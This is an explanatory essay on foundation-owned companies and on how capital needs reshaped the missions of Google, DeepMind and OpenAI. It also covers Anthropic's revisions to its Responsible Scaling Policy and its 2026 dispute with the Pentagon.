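| Carl Zeiss (optics and glass) | The science ministers of two German states head it | All its shares in the two parent companies, Carl Zeiss and Schott | Mainly scientific research and teaching |
| Carlsberg (beer) | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters | A majority of the votes | Research, a museum and the arts |
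| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Mostly the existing board, with some members elected by employees | Its special voting shares | Research, health and social causes, and investment |

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Zeiss foundation in 1889 and soon gave it his share of the business. Besides covering science, its 1896 charter provided for paid holidays and pensions for employees and limited top salaries to ten times the average worker's pay. The charter could not protect the company from governments. After the Second World War, American forces moved leading staff to the west, the authorities in the Soviet zone took over the original works in Jena, and two Zeiss companies competed until German reunification.

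The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to run a research laboratory, and later left the foundation his brewery. In 1883 the laboratory's scientists found a way to grow pure yeast, and Jacobsen shared the yeast with rival brewers. The laboratory's scientists also invented the pH scale, which Walden later used to purify insulin. Jacobsen could be this generous partly because his brewery was very profitable, and better beer from competitors did it little harm.

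Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk also have outside shareholders. Their foundations keep control by holding shares with ten times as many votes as ordinary ones. If a foundation owns a fraction a of the company, all in these special shares, its fraction of the votes is

10a / (10a + 1 − a)

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through its holding company, owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk and has about 77% of the votes. Some of its shares are ordinary, and the rest carry ten times as many votes. If it held only the ten-vote shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, a quarter of the company would be enough to give it 77% of the votes, and it would keep a majority as long as it owned more than one-eleventh.

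### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

The evidence does not support the prediction of standard economic theory that foundation-owned companies will be badly run. The theory predicts this because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer if the company does well and no investor can take it over. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than those owned by individuals or by many small shareholders. German foundation-owned firms, however, have done slightly worse financially than similar companies. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but depends on good governance.

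Foundation-owned companies differ from other companies more clearly in behaviour than in profit. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that they changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that these companies have a stable and growing workforce, but this does not show that they grow faster than other companies.

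Survival figures are especially prone to selection problems, because founders rarely create a foundation for a business that is about to fail. Suppose 10% of companies close each year during their first 20 years and 2% a year after that, whoever owns them. A new company has an 8% chance of surviving 40 years. A company that is already 20 years old when its founder gives it to a foundation has a 45% chance of surviving another 40. The foundation-owned company would look more than five times as durable even if the foundation had no effect.

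Comparing companies of the same age and size reduces this problem, but founders who give away their companies may also have been unusually cautious managers. Some of the difference in survival also follows from the rules on selling, because an ordinary company may disappear from the records when a competitor buys it at a good price, while a foundation that cannot sell will keep its company going. Low borrowing is probably a more genuine cause of survival, since companies with little debt can withstand several bad years, though the same caution can make them miss opportunities.

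### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed it was willing to use its votes. Novo Nordisk had led the market for weight-loss drugs with Wegovy but fell behind Lilly. By May 2025 its shares had lost more than half their value in about a year, and that month the company announced that its chief executive would leave. His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and soon announced about 9,000 job cuts.

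The foundation also wanted to change the board. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, the directors proposed adding some new expertise while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted a much more extensive change. They could not agree, and in October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected replacements that the foundation had proposed. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk who also chaired the foundation. The chief executive of the foundation's holding company and four employee-elected directors kept their seats.

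This is good evidence that a foundation can remove a board quickly once it decides to, but much weaker evidence that foundations protect a social purpose. The foundation acted because Novo Nordisk was losing ground commercially, and BioSpace reports that the foundation wanted more aggressive changes to revive the company. It did not use its votes similarly when American insulin prices were rising. This did not violate its charter, which requires it to provide a stable basis for the company's business as well as support science and humanitarian causes. A profitable company can also pay for more grants. A foundation can be expected to put patients' costs ahead of profits only if its charter clearly requires it to.

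### Weaknesses of foundation control

A board that chooses its own successors can make serious mistakes without anyone voting it out. Danish authorities supervise foundations and must approve major changes to their charters, but they do not judge commercial strategy. Some foundations have outsiders choose their leaders, as Carlsberg does with scholars and Zeiss with government ministers. These outsiders are less likely to protect a friend on the board, but the scholars may know little about brewing and the ministers may have political aims. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, also depends heavily on who chooses the trustees.

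Having the same person chair the foundation and the company removes another check. Danish foundation-owned companies have tended to perform better when the foundation is more independent of the company's management. Sørensen's two positions made the 2025 changes easier to carry out, but they also made him responsible for judging his own work.

A foundation-owned company can also be slow to correct its mistakes. Investors who doubted Novo Nordisk's strategy could sell their shares but not outvote the foundation, and shareholders other than the foundation bore about 72% of the fall in the company's value. A foundation that keeps control with a smaller stake bears even less of the cost of its mistakes. In an ordinary company, a hostile investor might have forced changes sooner, but might also have cut research that would take ten years to pay off.

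Raising capital is the hardest problem for a company with an expensive technology. A foundation can rarely afford to buy many new shares, so its stake shrinks when the company sells them to others. If the foundation starts with a quarter of the company in ten-vote shares, the company can issue about 175 new ordinary shares for every 100 existing shares of both kinds before the foundation loses its majority of the votes. The foundation would then receive only one-eleventh of any dividends, so it would have much less to spend on its cause unless the new money had greatly increased profits.

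Carlsberg's charter originally required the foundation to own more than half of the company. In 2007 the foundation changed this rule, which let Carlsberg sell new shares the next year to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept most of the votes, but it had relaxed a restriction that had looked permanent when the company needed money. Zeiss's foundation cannot sell shares in the parent company, so in 2016 Zeiss instead sold 24.9% of its chip-equipment subsidiary to the subsidiary's main customer, the Dutch company ASML, for €1 billion. The money helped Zeiss develop optics for the machines that make the most advanced chips. ASML had a strong reason to invest because it could not build those machines without Zeiss. A company that needs far more money, from investors who could put it elsewhere, will find it harder to refuse them control, even if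 it has a protected owner such as the OpenAI Foundation.

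## How the need for capital changed Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

Carlsberg and Zeiss already had profitable businesses when they had to raise large sums, but an AI laboratory may need billions of dollars before it has earned anything. Mission drift under this pressure has four steps. First, costs rise beyond what the founders or donors can pay. The organisation then takes outside money in exchange for a claim on its future income. The holders of these claims gain control over decisions, either through votes or because the organisation cannot manage without them. Finally, the leaders reinterpret the mission to permit what they now have to do.

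This drift doesn't require dishonesty, because leaders tend to compare each compromise with last year's position and not with the founding one. If five successive compromises each preserve 90% of what remains of the original purpose, only 59% is left, although no single decision looked like giving the purpose up. Drift can also happen without some of these steps. If a company drops a principle while its founders still control it, investors are probably not the main reason.

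### Google kept control and dropped its pledge anyway

As graduate students at Stanford, Larry Page and Sergey Brin argued in their 1998 paper describing their search engine that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". The next year they took $25 million from two venture capital firms, which wanted them to hire an experienced chief executive. In 2000 Google began selling labelled advertisements beside its search results.

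Google's 2004 listing documents included a letter from Page to future shareholders. Under the heading "Don't be evil", he wrote that Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". The founders also limited the new investors' power by holding shares that carried ten votes each. After the listing, Google's executives and directors held about 61% of the votes. In 2025 Page and Brin together still held just over half.

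The motto had its hardest test in 2018, when employees learned that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out some applications, including weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

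Giving up Maven cost Google little at the time. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, less than 0.01% of Google's 2017 revenue, though executives had hoped bigger ones would follow. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some security approvals the contract required.

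On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons. That July the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

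A shortage of capital cannot explain this decision. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, and its founders could outvote all other shareholders. Rivals' military sales and the war in Ukraine probably mattered more. Employees had also lost influence. Google had given way to employee protests in 2018, but in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The founders' votes were meant to protect Google's principles from other shareholders, but could not preserve them once the founders and their managers had changed their minds.

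### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders sold their company largely to pay for research. Hassabis found that raising money took up too much of his time, and no start-up could match Google's supply of computers. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders got Google to agree not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to have a board review the ethics and safety of DeepMind's work.

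Neither party published the terms, so outsiders could not check whether Google kept them. Google never named the board's members. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later, which gave Google a reason not to share DeepMind's plans with such a board again.

The founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and they considered structures similar to those of nonprofits. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed that year. It made its first profit in 2020, but almost all of its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind's researchers could have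 resigned, but they could not have taken the computers or the existing technology with them.

A smaller promise, about patient data, had already failed. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, wrote that data from DeepMind's work with British hospitals would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. Two years later Google announced it was taking over the hospital app and the team that made it. DeepMind told critics that the hospitals still controlled the data, but the change ended the independent panel that had reviewed the project.

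The military condition weakened more gradually. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with armed forces. In February 2025 Hassabis, who had insisted on the condition in 2014, and another executive explained why Google no longer ruled out work on weapons.

DeepMind fits the four steps much better than Google does, but it also benefited from Google's money. Google funded AlphaFold through years in which it earned almost nothing, and DeepMind's scientists might never have had that freedom at a company that depended on venture capital. The founders made the mistake of accepting promises that only Google could enforce. They had the most bargaining power just before the sale, as the University of Toronto did before its deal with Eli Lilly. Toronto used that power to put a date in the contract and keep the patents, whereas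 DeepMind handed over everything at once.

### OpenAI turns to investors

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid the problem by having no owners. When they announced the nonprofit in December 2015, they said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk had suggested announcing a funding commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. By 2021 donors had supplied about $133 million.

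OpenAI had far too little money to keep up with DeepMind, which spent about $442 million in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, a quarter of its running costs. The founders began discussing a for-profit company. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control, either through a majority stake or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board.

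OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It warned that it would need substantial resources and would publish less of its research because of safety concerns. It also promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and more than $13 billion over time.

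Microsoft's stake carried no votes, but OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and depended on Microsoft for most of its money. A clause in their agreement protected the nonprofit by excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and letting the nonprofit's board decide when OpenAI had built it. In principle, the board could have stopped Microsoft from using the most powerful systems. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such decision, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause.

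### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

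In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) argue that this was when the structure failed, because the board used its power to protect the mission, as it was meant to, and lost to commercial interests. They are right that formal control proved weak. A charity's board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make several hundred researchers stay, and without them OpenAI would have had little except a contract with Microsoft.

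The two sides may not have been fighting about the mission. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused Altman's dismissal. The directors had also explained so little that employees could reasonably have thought them incompetent. But many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. The letter does not show how many signed it for the money and how many because they trusted Altman.

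OpenAI's treatment of its safety work is better evidence of changed priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Team members later told reporters that they never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind and co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and about half of the company's safety researchers left during the year.

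### The 2025 recapitalisation

New investors in OpenAI wanted the caps on their returns removed. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could reduce the round to $20 billion if the change was not complete by the end of that year. These terms are the clearest evidence from the three companies that investors with a claim on a company's income can gain influence over its structure.

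In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees and outside experts objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had the power to challenge the plan. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a compromise on 28 October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later share issues have reduced the foundation's stake to about 22.5%, by one count.

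The attorneys general attached several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
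- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors is stronger protection than Danish foundations have, because it does not depend on how much the foundation owns. Danish foundations' ten-vote shares lose influence as a company issues new shares. The weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that the people supervising the company were mostly also running it. In April 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

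The foundation gave up its claim to everything OpenAI paid out beyond the old caps on returns to investors and employees, in exchange for a share of all payouts. Suppose those caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion, with everything after that going to the nonprofit. The real total was never public, and the table does not account for later dilution.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
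|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the foundation unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. But the founders had designed the caps for that case, in which AGI produces so much wealth that its owners should not keep it all. The foundation received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore part of what it gave up.

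OpenAI's stated mission also changed. Its tax filing for 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 said only that OpenAI would ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed that the references to safety and financial return were gone. However, the newer wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company did not invent it to suit its investors. The phrase about financial return was untrue by then, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it in any case.

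### Advertising and the delayed listing

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of advertising and AI unsettling and thought of advertisements as a "last resort". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, not to let them influence answers and not to show users' conversations to advertisers. It argued that the income would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits.

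That argument has some force, because roughly 19 out of 20 users were paying nothing. Google had made similar promises in 2000, and its later history suggests what could go wrong. In a 2019 email released in an antitrust case, the head of Google's search division complained that his staff were becoming more involved with advertising than was good for the product. Google had not sold places in its results, but executives who are short of revenue will look for ways to get people to search more often. An AI company in the same position may want longer conversations, and a rule against biased answers would not stop it from pursuing them.

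OpenAI has also moved towards selling shares to the public, though more slowly than Anthropic. It filed confidential listing documents in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds that September, and said the company's complicated structure existed for decisions like this, which were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

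The timing suggests that safety was not the main reason for the delay. By late June, after SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled following its listing, OpenAI was already leaning towards delaying its own. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. OpenAI's losses were widening by then, and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. OpenAI already had ordinary business reasons to wait, though Altman may well have cared about safety too.

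In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the IPO was expected in the first half of that year. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested. Some potential backers doubted the valuation (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*).

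Raising $20 billion at that price would take less than 2% of the company from its existing owners. The greater risk to the mission is that OpenAI has committed to spending that it can cover only by continuing to raise money or earning much more. Investors who know this can ask for better terms each time OpenAI raises money, as they did in 2024.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. At the trial, which began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, he accused them of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

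Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years. He told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk knew this, and had sued because he could not control the company and now owned a competitor, xAI. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk's attempts to gain more power had worried him.

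Documents from the time are more useful than these recollections, and are embarrassing to both sides. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building powerful AI, because "open" meant sharing the benefits and not necessarily the science. Musk replied, "Yup." In 2017 Musk discussed a for-profit company in which he would have a majority stake. These messages are hard to reconcile with his claim that the founders had firmly agreed on an open nonprofit.

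In a private journal from late 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He also wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed the structure three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal without describing the negotiations at the time, in which Musk was pressing for a for-profit company on his own terms. Even so, the entries show that Brockman recognised a moral obligation at the time. AP reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. Together, the documents suggest that by 2017 the founders mostly agreed that they needed investors but disagreed about who should be in charge.

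On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had filed the federal case in August 2024 and faced a three-year limit, so the main question was whether he should have known enough to sue by about August 2021. By then OpenAI had publicly created its capped-profit company and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion investment.

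The court therefore did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the mission. The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Even a ruling on the merits might have done little to settle that question, because the court would first have had to decide whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust. Most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak, according to an earlier Fortune analysis that Goldman quotes.

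Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk should have known was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Murray and Andhov expect an appeals court to consider only a narrow point of law about timing. They also conclude that private lawsuits are an unreliable way to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

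### Two readings of OpenAI's history

On one reading, commercial aims displaced OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models, let investors negotiate the removal of the limit on profits, failed to give its safety team the promised resources and adopted a business model that its chief executive had called a last resort. Each change increased the income of people who helped decide on it.

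The other reading is that a pure nonprofit would have failed at the mission. Donors had provided $133 million in about five years, and the largest models soon cost more than that to train. Investors' money also built a company that enriched the foundation, whose stake was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalisation, nearly a thousand times what donors had given by 2021. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. If OpenAI had remained a small charity, some other company would probably have built something like ChatGPT without any obligation to the public.

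The second reading explains 2019 well. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 on donations, and its founders gave investors limited returns and no control. It explains later events less well, because it depends on the assumption that OpenAI had to stay in the lead, which the charter didn't require. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has published its models and their training data for years without competing for first place. OpenAI could have chosen a similar role, or concentrated on safety research, although it would have had much less influence over how other companies built AI.

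The foundation's wealth is also ambiguous evidence. It is almost all in OpenAI shares, so the foundation loses money whenever it makes the company act against its commercial interests. The recapitalisation was a great success if the foundation's purpose was to give money away. But if the purpose was to make sure that nobody builds AGI recklessly, a large endowment helps only when the directors are willing to see its value fall.

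Board minutes from 2018 to 2025 would help to separate the two readings, because they could show whether the directors seriously considered cheaper research, government funding or investors who would accept the caps. Necessity would be a much better explanation if they looked for such funding and found none, but would look more like an excuse if they never looked. The foundation's grants will also be informative, especially any that pay for work that could hurt OpenAI's sales, such as independent tests of its models.

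The best evidence that OpenAI's purpose still guides its decisions would be a refusal that lost it money. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability. OpenAI would lose relatively little business if every competitor paused too, so such a pause would reveal little about its priorities. If the safety committee stopped a finished model while rivals were releasing theirs, and the company lost customers as a result, it would be much harder to argue that the purpose survived only in its documents.

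## Anthropic: holding principles inside a commercial company

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Two days later it turned down the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, despite threats of punishment. The same leaders made both decisions, so neither alone is a good guide to how firmly the company holds its principles.

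### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela ran safety and policy. They left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as they got larger, but that scaling alone would not make them safe. He denies that they left over Microsoft's investment, and says it was more productive to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

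Other accounts give more weight to personal conflict. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Dario Amodei clashed with Greg Brockman over who would work on language models. She also reports that Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board criticism of him, which they denied.

These accounts are compatible, since anyone who expects AI to be dangerous has good reason to care whether its developers' leaders are trustworthy. But if the founders mainly objected to OpenAI's methods, we would expect Anthropic to work differently, whereas if they mainly objected to its leaders, they could have used the same methods under new management. Anthropic has done some of each. Like OpenAI, it trained ever-larger models, took billions of dollars from cloud companies and sold a chatbot. It also published rules about when it would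 stop, and gave outsiders the power to elect directors.

The founders argued that careful people should build AI first, and also that a successful, careful company would raise its rivals' standards. If customers, recruits or governments came to expect a safeguard because Anthropic had it, other companies would have to match it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Rivals would have little reason to copy a laboratory that never took business from them, so the theory makes commercial success part of the mission. It also makes the two hard to tell apart, because almost anything that helps the company grow can count as serving the mission.

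One early decision did put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back to do more safety work and avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and ChatGPT dominated the consumer market by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

### The promise to pause, and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules on which safeguards must accompany more capable models. The first version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have the next level's safeguards in place before going further. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes the company as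 saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

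| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Made training and release depend on safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover less careful rivals |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop |
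| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause, and added Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Current version in December 2026 |

Some of the earlier changes fitted the rules to what the company was already doing. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one set of tests three days late. The next version of the rules lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. It said the lapses of 2024 had posed minimal risk, which is plausible, but outsiders can't rely much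 on a rule that the company changes whenever it becomes inconvenient.

The timing was more awkward in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an obligation it was getting close to triggering. Under the old rules, if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of that model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost less information than the change suggests.

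### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite partly by the difficulty of knowing when a model has become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more capable models were available before they ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND has defined a security standard, SL5, for stopping the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, and says that meeting it is "currently not possible".

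Anthropic's central argument was that if it stopped while rivals continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The gap between them is widest at the threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If better hardware and methods normally multiply a model's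 effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81, which is two years' progress in one.

Anthropic thinks that, at that point, every developer should be able to show that even a well-resourced state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. That would probably require security close to RAND's SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. These measures are useful, but the company could complete all of them and still fall short of the standard it thinks every developer should meet.

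The rewrite added some disclosure requirements in return. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the overall danger from its models and gives its reasons for continuing. It must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it was better on balance than keeping a promise the company was unlikely to honour. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better ones at similar cost, but Williams and Freund thought it could have made more binding promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models. These would have been a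 small burden, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a pause by one careful developer makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

### Who approves a release that relies on rivals' risks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other developers unavoidably create.

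That argument is sound for some kinds of misuse but weak for accidents. Suppose four companies' models could each help a terrorist equally well, and the terrorist needs only one. Withdrawing one model changes nothing, so each company can truthfully say that it adds no risk, although withdrawing all four would remove the danger. But a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own accidents less likely. If each of four models has an independent 1% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 3.9%, and withdrawing one model reduces it to about 3.0%.

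Requiring the board and the trust to agree as well should discourage Anthropic from using rivals' behaviour as an argument too freely. But management writes the report, so it decides first whether the decision relies heavily on that behaviour. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which gives the trustees a way to check management's judgement. Sharma asks what would happen if management, the board and the trust disagreed while a delay was costing the company money.

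### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025 and loosened its usual terms for national security work. It kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

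The government cancelled a contract, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work either.

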